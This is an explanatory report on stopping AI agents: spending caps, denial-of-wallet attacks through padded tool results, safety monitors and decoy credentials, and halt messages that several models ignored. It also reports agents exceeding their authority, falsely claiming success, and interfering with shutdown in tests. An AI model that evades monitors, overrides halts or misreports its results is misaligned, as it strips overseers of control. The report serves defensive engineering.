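Several agents sharing a budget can overspend it despite such a check. Khan gave three agents a shared budget of 60 thousandths of a cent and a call that cost 23. Without reservations, all three agents saw an untouched budget and made their calls, spending 69 in each of the 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation of 31 for each call, spending stayed within the budget every time, but only one agent got to make its call, although the budget would have covered two. Khan ran the model at a setting that makes its output nearly identical each time, so the trials show how the fault works but are little evidence of how often it occurs.

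Khan also compared a reserving budget with five common setups on a task with a two-cent limit. Three of the setups were turn caps in different frameworks, and two were meters that count the cost after each call. All five went over the limit in all 30 runs, while the reserving budget never did. Khan wrote the reserving budget in Rust, whose compiler rejects code that would spend the same money twice, but a four-line Python counter worked equally well for a single agent.

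How much work a spending limit refuses depends on how it estimates the cost of each call. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the median was 2.5 times. Exact token counts brought reservations close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. In a trial of 40 tasks on a production framework, with a five-cent cap, the default method let 22 finish, refused 18 and left about a fifth of the money unspent.

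The guarantee also depends on step 1 using a true maximum. Some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on reply length does not cover, and Khan reports that early estimates for such models were wrong by a factor of ten before tuning. For these models, Khan recommends the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control, with reservations as a backup.

### Runaway bills and where the stories come from

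The best-known runaway bill is for $47,000, from a loop between AI agents in 2025. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the account from GetOnStack, which says it paid the bill. According to that account, four agents were researching market data when one asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the exchange went on for 11 days before anyone noticed. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to a Medium post that the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who published it.

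The story therefore seems to go back to a first-hand account, but a fairly weak one. The weekly costs in ZenML's summary are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658 and leave more than $21,000 of the reported total unexplained. ZenML also notes that GetOnStack used the story to promote a product for preventing such bills. Later versions add no evidence. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) cites only another blog post, and freeCodeCamp gives no source. Whatever the true total was, a weekly cap of $500 would have tripped in the second week.

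freeCodeCamp also describes a loop in Claude Code that supposedly cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. It gives no source for this either, and a search for a first-hand account found none. The wide range is another reason to doubt the figure.

Khan's cases are smaller but easier to check, because each one links to a public report. The largest is one user's unintended bill of about $2,150. A fault that kept Claude Code compressing its own history cost another user $235 in four days. Khan found no case in which developers fixed the fault before at least one user had paid for it.

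Fortune's *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (2026) gives a chief executive's own account of an agent that wasted $1,000 in tokens. 3DTested's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a Mexican software company that usually paid $180 a month until someone stole its key and ran up the $82,314 within two days. That account appears to come from one of the company's developers, posting as RatonVaquero. A thief with the key can bypass any limit inside the agent's loop, so only a cap at the provider could have stopped those charges.

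### Attacks that run up a victim's bill

Attackers can also run up a bill without stealing a key. Zhang and colleagues study "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which the attacker controls only the results of a tool the agent already uses. The tool returns a plausible, heavily padded page with an invitation to request the next one. The agent keeps requesting pages, and the victim pays for the model to reread all the padding on every call.

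Across 243 test runs, the total input reached as much as 14,293 times the size of the first prompt. The most expensive session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive harmless one. A thousand sessions a day at that maximum would cost $3,400. The team also audited 95 public tool servers and related projects, and found code that enforces any relevant safeguard in 17 of them and a cost limit in only one.

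Such attacks are hard to spot because the agent can still do its job. In a simulated environment, *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) raised the cost of a request by up to 658 times while the agent still completed the task correctly. *OverServe* (2026) pairs a status tool with a request that makes the agent wait for updates to settle. In one example, an agent that normally needs 5 tool calls made 42 when the updates kept coming. Of these, 38 were status checks, and the agent stopped only at its 40-turn limit. The limit worked, but it also determined how much the attacker could waste. A detector for identical calls might have stopped the run sooner, since the status tool takes no arguments and every check is therefore the same.

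A spending cap limits the victim's loss but also lets an attacker stop the task by padding a tool result to use up the budget. Zhang and colleagues therefore also limit the prompt's size, its growth and the number of repeated tool calls, and apply these limits before a tool's result goes back to the model. Together the controls stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replays. In a live test they blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 harmless tasks finish. The harmless tasks had only four steps each, so the test gives little evidence of how often the controls would interrupt longer tasks.

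Shortening the history reduces both the attacker's leverage and the cost of normal use. In the same study, keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36 per cent. When old tool results were deleted, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them. When they were compressed instead, it completed 10 of 12 with one provider's model and 11 of 12 with another's.

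### When the cap cuts off useful work

A long run may be expensive because it is stuck or because the task is large, and a spending cap stops both kinds. *The token cost of long agent runs compounds harder than I expected* reports one developer's measurements of 66 real sessions, in which a tiny fraction of very long sessions accounted for most of the spending. A cap low enough to save much money would have cut off those sessions, including any that were doing valuable work. Stopping a shared account does wider damage. When a prepaid Gemini balance reaches zero, every key in every project on that account stops working at once.

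A warning gives people time to step in. Claude Code warns developers at 75 and 95 per cent of their gateway cap, and Google Cloud sends emails at 50, 80 and 100 per cent. These warnings are useful only if somebody can respond before the money runs out. An agent spending $3 a minute goes from 95 per cent of a $500 cap to the full amount in just over eight minutes.

The agent software can use the warning too. With a $50 cap, it might stop starting new work at $45 and use some of the remaining $5 to finish the current step and save a checkpoint, a record from which another run can continue. A half-finished transaction needs more care. Developers often have to build an orderly shutdown themselves. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK who conceded that the SDK had nothing "amazing" for runs that exceed their turn limit.

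A checkpoint should hold a short summary of the work as well as the full history. In the table's example, the prompt for the fiftieth call is 103,000 tokens long. A new run that starts from the opening prompt and a 3,000-token summary begins with 8,000 tokens and rereads the old files only if needed. The summary may leave out a detail, so the full history should stay available.

If the work is worth more money, someone can approve an extension. Administrators of Anthropic's enterprise plan, for example, can work through a queue of members' requests for higher limits. The approver should add a fixed sum, such as another $20, and leave the cap in force. A budget that refills automatically can't guarantee that the cap stays in force. In Google Cloud, if an administrator lifts a cap after it has tripped, it won't trip again that month unless the administrator also raises the amount, so lifting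 it for one legitimate task can leave every other agent in the project without a limit.

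## Choosing what should trigger a safety stop

A spending limit directly tracks the loss it guards against, though sometimes with a delay. Harm can't be measured in the same way, so a safety stop has to rely on signs that an agent is doing harm or is about to. Every such sign is sometimes wrong, which can cause either a false trip that halts an agent when nothing was wrong or a missed trip that leaves a harmful agent running.

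The table lists seven possible triggers, from the most direct sign of harm to the least direct.

| Signal | What it catches | When it fires | What sets it off wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden or irreversible action | A single disastrous command | Before the action, if the check comes before the tool | Safe commands that resemble dangerous ones |
| Volume of writes or deletions | Bulk damage from ordinary commands | When the count reaches the limit | Planned clean-ups |
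| Repeated permission refusals | An agent that keeps pushing at a boundary | After several blocked attempts | A legitimate task that the rules don't foresee |
| Use of a decoy credential | An agent trying access that nobody gave it | After it has found the decoy and tried it | A helpful agent that tries any key it finds |
| Score from a monitoring model | Harm that no fixed rule describes | Anywhere from before the action to after the run | Unfamiliar tools and tasks |
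| Tool error rate | Broken tools and agents that are guessing | After enough failures to fill the count | Outages and routine errors |
| Loss of a keep-alive signal | Crashed or disconnected agents | After two or three missed signals | Network faults |

### Forbidden actions and bulk deletions

A rule against a particular action can prevent the harm completely, because it blocks the agent's request before the tool carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than twenty default rules for the company's coding agent, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code, and bypassing reviews on shared systems. By August 2026, Anthropic had also added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. The classifier that checks the agent's actions is never supposed to approve these, so a user who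 wants one has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier blocked commands that would have killed processes across about 2,000 units of running software and destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

Rules work badly when they match the text of a command instead of its effect. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, built artificial coding runs in which the agent turns harmful at a known step. A set of 847 text patterns flagged 86 per cent of the harmful runs, but more than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. The alert came at the first harmful step or within the next three in only 23 per cent of the flagged runs, about what random timing would achieve, so the patterns gave a timely warning in roughly a fifth of all harmful runs. A detector that judged the meaning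 of each step reached 89 per cent on the same timing measure, but the team found no method that combined early alerts with high coverage and few false alarms.

A check can also misfire because it was trained for a different task. *Parallax* (2026), a design for screening agents' actions, blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions at its strictest setting. A classifier trained on the text of malicious prompts caused 14 of these errors by misclassifying ordinary requests to write files or send emails. At the default setting, the system sent the requests that the classifier tended to misclassify to a fuller evaluation instead, and it blocked none of the 50. However, 50 is a small sample, and a system that wrongly blocks 6 per cent of legitimate actions would still block none of 50 about one time in twenty.

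A limit on the number of actions catches damage that can't be seen in any single command. Microsoft builds one into Entra Connect, a program that copies a company's user directory to the cloud. If an update contains more than 500 deletions, the program stops before deleting anything and emails the administrators, who must check the list and lift the protection to let the update through. Renaming a department can trigger the stop, which may still be useful because the renaming can mistakenly queue everyone in that department for deletion. If the mass deletion was planned, the stop is a false alarm. For companies that often delete in bulk, Microsoft recommends raising the limit rather than switching the protection off.

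The program can stop before deleting anything because it can count the whole batch first. An agent usually deletes items one at a time, so a running count with the same limit would allow 500 deletions before stopping it. Operators can make the agent submit its deletions as a batch, which allows the same early stop, or they can set the limit close to normal use. If an agent never deletes more than 12 records in a normal run, a limit of 20 is more sensible than 500. The limit should count records rather than commands, since one command can delete a whole table.

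### Refusals and decoys

Claude Code's breaker trips after three refused actions in a row or twenty in a session, and it ends the process if no person is present to take over. Tripping this late does little harm, because the classifier has already blocked each attempt. Anthropic measured a false refusal rate of 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real tool calls. If errors were independent, any three consecutive calls would all be wrongly refused about once in 16 million times. The real rate is probably higher, because an agent with a legitimate task that the rules don't foresee will keep making similar requests and being wrongly refused.

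This count is only as reliable as the classifier behind it. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the classifier missed 17 per cent. In most of those misses, it recognized the danger but took something the user had said as permission. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a less favorable test, in which automatic mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81 per cent) that went beyond the agent's authority. The testers designed the 128 scenarios to be difficult for the classifier, so that rate is probably too high for everyday use. But the 17 per cent comes from a small sample and may be too low for ambiguous requests.

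A decoy credential is a fake password or key that no legitimate task needs, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple estimate of how often a decoy works. If an agent can see *m* real credentials and *k* decoys and an attacker makes it leak one at random, the chance that it leaks a decoy is

*k* / (*m* + *k*)

Three decoys beside one real key give 75 per cent. The estimate fails if anything in the agent's surroundings shows which key is real.

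Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against a small model told to extract records from a server that leaked its own key. The agent succeeded in all 20 runs. Closing the leak or replacing the leaked key with a decoy reduced this to zero. The decoy prevented no more extractions than closing the leak, but it also identified the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of 20 runs. Placement seems to matter a lot. In an earlier trial, with one run for each of two setups, the agent ignored decoys placed beside a working leak.

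*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) claims that any call to a decoy tool proves an attack "with one hundred percent precision", but its evaluation did not include the detector. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, however, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the decoy, used it instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi concludes that the use of a decoy is strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and recommends a reversible response, such as blocking only that agent for 15 minutes.

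### Monitor scores, errors and silence

A monitoring model reads the record of a run and scores how suspicious it looks. It can catch harm that no rule covers, but its scores can become useless in a new setting. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on one collection of runs and tested them on another. None did better than chance at telling hijacked agents from normal ones, even though one type was almost perfect when trained and tested within the second collection. A general-purpose language model did much better when asked whether each action served a goal that the user hadn't set. Operators should therefore retest an agent's monitor after giving the agent new tools.

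All monitors miss some behavior that an agent or attacker deliberately conceals. After Anthropic strengthened Claude Code's classifier, it still missed 7 per cent of attacks built to defeat it.

A score also has no effect until a developer writes code to stop the agent in response to it. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) examined version 0.2.16 of LangChain, a popular agent framework. LangChain's default stopping conditions include a cap on the number of steps, but none is triggered by a safety warning.

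Tool errors are a weaker sign of harm. A sudden rise may mean that a service has changed or that the agent is guessing at file names, but deleting the wrong customer's record produces no error. Fowler warns that some errors are normal and should not trip a breaker. A coding agent, for instance, gets errors when it runs failing tests as part of its job. The agent's own reports are also unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents claimed success in 3 per cent of their failures in one group of tasks and up to 48 per cent in others. A breaker that counts failures should therefore check the actual state of the database or file system.

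The keep-alive signal is the least direct of the seven. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting agents' status, has each agent declare how often it will send a signal. The server marks the agent unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence (75 seconds for a 30-second interval), which allows for one lost message and some network delay. A silent agent may have crashed, or it may still be working behind a broken connection. An agent that is doing harm can also keep signalling on time. Silence is therefore a good reason to block an agent's tools as a precaution, but it is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

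Agents can also lose contact with whatever supervises them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each agent a limited lifespan, so that it shuts down by itself if the agent that started it is gone.

### How likely harm must be before a stop pays

None of these signals is certain, so an operator has to decide how much suspicion is enough. Let *p* be the probability that a run is harmful, given the signals. Let *F* be the harm a false trip causes, including lost work and the time someone spends restarting the agent. Let *H* be the harm a stop would prevent.

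If the operator stops the run, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the stop is a waste only when the run was harmless. If the operator lets it continue, the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Stopping is cheaper when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

Suppose a false trip costs $50. If an agent stuck in a loop would waste another $200 before reaching its budget, a cost trigger should stop it once the chance that something is wrong reaches 50/250, or 20 per cent. If the agent might delete a database worth $100,000, a safety trigger should stop it at 50/100,050, or about 0.05 per cent. Safety triggers should therefore be far more sensitive than cost triggers, in this example about 400 times more. An operator who uses the same sensitivity for both will either interrupt cheap loops constantly or let serious harm through.

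*H* includes only the harm that a stop can still prevent. If an alert arrives when 90 per cent of the $100,000 loss has already happened, *H* is $10,000 and the threshold rises to 0.5 per cent. A late alert therefore has to be more certain to justify a stop.

The rule also needs an actual probability of harm, and a monitor's raw score isn't one. A score of 0.9 may correspond to a 90 per cent chance of harm or a 2 per cent chance, depending on how common harm is. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, gives each agent a risk budget for changes alongside its token and time budgets. It treats the acceptable risk as something to calibrate for each installation rather than leave to the language model.

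Operators can calibrate the threshold on past runs. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold so that harmless runs exceed it no more often than that. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested such methods on a monitor that looks for mistakes in mathematical solutions. A single calibrated threshold kept false alarms to the chosen rate and raised alarms earlier than some more elaborate methods. Disasters are much rarer than mathematical mistakes, though, so a company may have too few harmful runs to measure how many its threshold would miss.

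Some harms, such as an injury to a patient, have no sensible price. As *H* grows, the threshold approaches zero, so the rule favors forbidding the action or requiring a person's approval every time.

### Nine true alarms and 500 false ones

When harmful runs are rare, as they usually are, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of a company's 100,000 agent runs are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others would flag 9 harmful runs and about 500 harmless ones.

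- **True alarms:** 90 per cent of 10, which is 9.
- **False alarms:** 0.5 per cent of 99,990, which is about 500.

Only 9 of the 509 alarms, or 1.8 per cent, are true. Under the stopping rule, the monitor can still be worth using if the harmful runs it stops would have done enough damage. The 500 false alarms cost $25,000, at $50 each. If each harmful run would have caused $100,000 of damage, stopping all nine prevents $900,000. If each would have wasted only $200, stopping them saves $1,800, and the company would do better without the monitor.

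Even a safety trigger can be too sensitive. Suppose the company could catch the tenth harmful run by letting the false-alarm rate rise to 5 per cent. That would add about 4,500 false trips, costing $225,000, to prevent $100,000 of harm. About one in 4,500 of the extra alarms would be correct, which is below the threshold of one in 2,000.

Reviewers' time is often the tighter constraint. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 509 alarms would take about 127 hours. A reviewer who finds about 55 false alarms for every real one may also start dismissing alarms without checking them properly, and could dismiss the 9 real cases too.

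Published test results make monitors look better than this because harmful runs are common in the tests. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples. One of their detectors scored a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen normal one 88 per cent of the time, but when attacks made up 2 per cent of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If its error rates stayed the same with one harmful run in 10,000, as in the example above, it would raise about 2,500 false alerts for every true one.

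### A second check or a smaller stop

Giving each flagged run a second, stronger check before anyone stops it can reduce false alarms. In the example, this check would examine 509 runs instead of 100,000, so it can be slow and expensive. At $1 a run, it would cost $509. If it confirms 8 of the 9 harmful runs and clears 98 per cent of the 500 harmless ones, people are left with 8 true alarms and 10 false ones.

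The second check reviews only what the first one flags, so it can't catch a harmful run that the first one missed. The first check should therefore flag too much, and the second should clear the false alarms. In Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, for example, a quick yes-or-no check errs toward blocking, and the same model then reasons through only the flagged actions.

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
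|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls wrongly refused (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overstepping actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes 95 per cent of the wrong refusals, but it also clears some actions that the first had rightly flagged. That is probably worthwhile for coding on one's own machine. For an agent with access to a bank's payment system, *H* is much larger, and an operator may prefer to accept the 8.5 per cent or send the flagged actions to a person.

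Developers use the same arrangement to screen conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) checks all of a model's traffic with a detector that uses very little compute, then passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds, in which only the uncertain cases between them go to the model that uses more compute.

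The other way to cope with false alarms is to limit what each one stops. Claude Code refuses only the suspicious action and lets the agent carry on, so a mistake usually means one retry, according to Anthropic. A long run gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. With a false refusal rate of 0.4 per cent, a run with 200 checked actions has a 55 per cent chance of at least one wrong refusal, so if each refusal ended the run, more than half of such runs would end needlessly.

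A smaller stop also justifies a more sensitive trigger, because it lowers *F*. If a wrong refusal costs 50 cents instead of $50, the threshold for a $100,000 harm falls from one in 2,000 to one in 200,000. The 4,500 extra false trips that were too expensive at $50 each would cost $2,250 in total, which is worth paying to catch the tenth harmful run.

After a small stop, the agent stays active and can try something else, so the operator still needs a larger stop as a backup. Claude Code uses a count of refusals to trigger one. The operator could also pause the run, since a harmless run loses little work by waiting two minutes for the stronger check.

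### One agent, one customer or the whole fleet

Whether a count triggers a stop depends on whose actions it includes. Suppose each agent may delete 20 records an hour. If 200 agents delete 15 each, the fleet can lose 3,000 records in an hour without triggering a stop. An hourly limit of 500 for the whole fleet would prevent this, but one busy agent could use up the shared allowance and stop the other 199.

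Brooker objects that circuit breakers turn partial failures into complete ones. To avoid this, a breaker would have to predict whether a particular call will work, but the results of other calls may not help it do so, and the caller usually doesn't know enough about the system behind the service. The objection also applies to safety stops for agents, because a fleet-wide breaker that trips when one customer's agent reads a malicious document stops work for every other customer.

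*Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) describes a compromise suggested by some of Brooker's readers, in which the breaker blocks only retries and lets each first attempt through. For an agent, this could mean blocking retries of a failed action without interrupting its other work. But a first attempt can do all the damage, so the compromise is better for handling faulty services than for preventing dangerous actions.

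The stopping rule can also be used to decide when a fleet-wide stop is worth its cost. Stopping 1,000 agents at $50 each costs $50,000. If only one of them could cause $100,000 of harm, the threshold for stopping them all is 50,000/150,000, or 33 per cent, and it is better to stop just that agent. If a faulty update has reached all 1,000 and each could cause the same harm, *H* is $100 million and the threshold falls back to 0.05 per cent. Brooker's objection is therefore much weaker when the agents share a fault than when the fault is local.

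A fleet-level trigger should detect signs of a shared fault. Forty refusals from one agent suggest a problem with that agent, while one refusal from each of forty agents suggests a bad update or a poisoned source that they all read. The total number of refusals is the same in both cases, but counting the agents or customers affected distinguishes them. Operators can keep separate counts for each agent, each customer and the whole fleet, and stop the smallest group that contains the fault.

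This requires reliable identities. In a test on Google Cloud, Ghifiardi's system blocked an attacker within about 0.3 seconds of its trying to log in to a decoy service, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. But the system told clients apart by network address. Several customers behind one office connection can share an address, and blocking one would block them all.

### Breakers for large groups of agents

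When agents trade with or delegate to one another, the group may cause harm even if each agent stays within its own limits. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers the possibility that many limited agents could together reach a human level of general ability that none has alone. It proposes keeping such agents in a controlled market with automatic circuit breakers.

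The breakers would watch the market as a whole. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools. The response would come in tiers:

1. Raise the price of transactions, or limit the request rate, for the particular agents or part of the market involved.
2. Pause all non-essential activity across the system.

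A halt would automatically trigger an analysis of the problem. Full activity would resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. For sudden gains in ability, the team suggests quarantining the agents involved and giving them strict resource quotas.

The tiers partly address Brooker's objection, because the mildest response affects only a few agents and slows them without stopping them. The triggers are less convincing as signs of harm, since transactions also rise quickly when a market is popular, and new tools may be useful. The paper gives no numerical thresholds, so readers can't work out how often such a breaker would trip when nothing is wrong.

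Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, so they recommend changing the trigger conditions and keeping them secret from the participants. But secrecy also prevents the owner of a well-behaved agent from designing it to avoid the limit.

A search found no direct test of these breakers, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development in practice. The nearest evidence comes from Ghifiardi's trials with groups of six to eight agents, which tested only the decoy trigger. In one trial, the system cut off three of five attacking agents without affecting the others. None of the five extracted any records, but this is weak evidence for the defense, because they all kept requesting an address that didn't exist.

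Financial markets have used trading limits and halts for years, but researchers who build AI traders have mostly not adopted them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed academic designs for trading agents and found none that describes pre-trade limits or a kill switch outside the language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends simpler limits that operators can set now, which are platform-wide ceilings on the number of agents running at once and on their rate of requests. These ceilings can't be used to distinguish a harmful group of agents from a busy one, but they limit how fast either can grow.

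## Putting the stop where it blocks actions

A stop that triggers at the right time still won't prevent harm if it acts in the wrong place. Suppose a company's agent is emailing the wrong invoices to customers. The operator could tell the agent to stop, end its loop, or cancel the run through the agent framework (the software library developers use to build agents). The operator could also refuse the agent's calls at a gateway, revoke its key to the email service, cut its network connection, or shut down the machine. These seven enforcement points differ in speed and in what they leave running.

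| Enforcement point | When it takes effect | What may keep running | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the conversation | At the agent's next turn, if it complies | Everything, if it doesn't | Harmless agents that read the same message |
| Agent's loop | Before the next tool call, if the loop checks there | The current tool call, background jobs, sub-agents with their own loops | That agent's unfinished work |
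| Framework's pause or cancel function | The operator sees it at once, but actions may land later | Parallel branches, tools on other threads | Healthy parts of the same run |
| Tool gateway | At the next action that reaches it | The agent's model calls, and any tool that bypasses the gateway | Legitimate calls that match the block |
| Credentials | At once if the service checks for revocation, otherwise when the token expires | Requests the service has already accepted, other valid tokens | Everything else that uses the same credential |
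| Network | At the next attempt to send data | Jobs on remote services, changes to local files | Logging and clean-up over the same connection |
| Machine | When its processes end | Remote jobs, valid tokens, agents on other machines | Every other program there, and unsaved evidence |

The inner points disturb little else, but they work only if the agent or its own software behaves correctly.

### Asking the agent to stop

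Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a routine health check to run on a server. After the first or second command, a halt order arrived, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it came in the output. When it came as a message, they mentioned it in all 20 runs but still finished the job, running about 2.5 more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order came in the output. Newer models may comply more often, but an operator can't know a model's rate without testing it.

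A website's owner may want to halt a harmful agent that belongs to someone else, and a message on the page may be the only means available. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test such messages. It contains 550 harmful requests, from harassment to scanning sites for weaknesses, all worded to get around a model's refusals. It also includes 250 harmless tasks to measure how the messages affect legitimate agents.

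The team tested four kinds of agent:

- **Default:** reads text only.
- **Resistant:** has standing instructions to ignore stop messages.
- **Multimodal:** also reads images.
- **Uncensored:** runs on a version of Qwen 3.5 without its safety training.

The first three ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The stop message was always on the second page the agent visited. Some models refuse a harmful task before they reach that page, so the halt rate excludes those runs. If 20 per cent of runs end in an early refusal and 40 per cent halt at the message, the halt rate is 40/80, or 50 per cent.

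| Stop message | Average halt rate on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks completed (GPT-5.2 only) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, wording found by an automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Character string optimized to cause refusals | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The highest rate was 98.1 per cent, for AutoGuard against the multimodal agent on Grok-4.3. The average across all the messages was 46.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 8.9 per cent for Gemma 4. Against the resistant agents, the rate was only 16.4 per cent for AutoGuard and 7.7 per cent for the direct command. The legal warning stopped almost none of the uncensored agent's runs.

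Real halt rates would probably be lower, because an agent might never open the page with the message. Lee and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and they measured whether agents halted, not whether harm occurred. More seriously, the messages also stop harmless agents. The team suggests placing them only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. That might suit a site owner with no better option, but a company that runs its own agent has more reliable ways to stop it.

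Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, as Munirathinam notes, which is a further reason to keep the stop outside the agent.

### Ending the loop

In another experiment, Munirathinam added a small program to the agent's loop that read each tool result and ended the loop if it found the halt order. The program stopped all 120 runs across six models and didn't stop any of the 60 runs that had no order. When the agents received the order without the program, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs and took 195 further actions in total. The program's result is expected because it doesn't depend on the model following the order, but the program can't stop anything outside that loop.

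Where the agent's loop checks for a stop signal determines which actions the signal can block. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software around the model, compares checking once per step with checking before every tool call. If the model requests five tool calls in one step and someone presses stop during the first, a loop that checks once per step still runs the other four. Checking before each call blocks them.

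The loop must also withdraw any open approval requests, or someone may later approve an action for a run that has ended. It must stop the agent's helpers, the current command and any programs that command started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* records one failure to do this, in which killing a run just as it began left its command running.

*Agentao* (2026), a design for agent software, lets the operator cancel background sub-agents as well as the main agent. However, it can cancel only tools that support cancellation, so other tools keep running until they finish.

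### Four requirements and six frameworks

*Stop Means Stop*, published in July 2026, tests the pause and cancel functions that frameworks provide. Its only author is Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London. The study sets four requirements for the actions that a stop should control:

1. **Pause:** no such action takes effect between the request for approval and the person's decision.
2. **Rejection:** a rejected action never takes effect.
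3. **Resumption:** no action takes effect twice when a run resumes.
4. **Cancellation or timeout:** once the operator has seen the stop, no further action from that run takes effect.

Frameworks don't formally guarantee any of this. Khan infers the requirements from the functions' names and documentation. For instance, LangGraph's documentation describes a way to "pause graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow stops.

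For each of the first tests, Khan wrote a minimal program that used ordinary functions in place of a language model agent and logged each action that took effect. The program then paused, resumed, cancelled or timed out, and the log showed whether any action had broken the requirement. Each test had a yes-or-no result, which was the same in at least three separate environments.

| Framework | Action runs during an approval pause | Action runs twice on resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
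|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Lands after the deadline, but before the timeout error appears |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The approval pause fails because a framework can run several branches of a workflow at once, and an approval request suspends only its own branch. Suppose one branch pauses for a manager to approve closing a customer's account while another emails the customer to confirm the closure. The email goes out before the manager decides, so a rejection can't stop it.

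Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval request. All 577 actions that shared a step with the request ran during the pause. The 331 parallel actions due in later steps did not, nor did the 363 actions that depended on the approval. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid this fault by making every risky action depend on the approval.

Repeated actions come from how a framework resumes after a pause. LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, so a step that charges a card and then asks for approval to ship the goods would charge the card twice. The frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work so that they don't repeat it.

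Cancellation often fails when a tool runs on a separate thread, because the framework can't interrupt that thread. In three of the Python frameworks, tools written to be interruptible stopped cleanly.

Later documentation supports the cancellation results. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the stop functions of seven frameworks and protocols. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A more recent version of OpenAI's toolkit still can't stop ordinary, non-interruptible tools.

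### How often live models cause a leak

A risky action can leak through during a pause only if the model requests it alongside another call. To see how often this happens, Khan connected four models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times on three tasks. The workflow had the approval pause on one branch and the risky action on another.

| Model | Runs in which the action leaked (of 300) |
|---|---|
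| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

The action leaked in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18 per cent. It leaked every time a model requested the combination, as expected from the earlier tests. The 18 per cent is a poor estimate of the rate in everyday use, because the study used three tasks that were especially likely to produce the combination.

The leak was much rarer on more natural tasks. Khan also ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks created by other researchers. The models usually looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 groups of calls that included a change also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 groups, but Claude never did.

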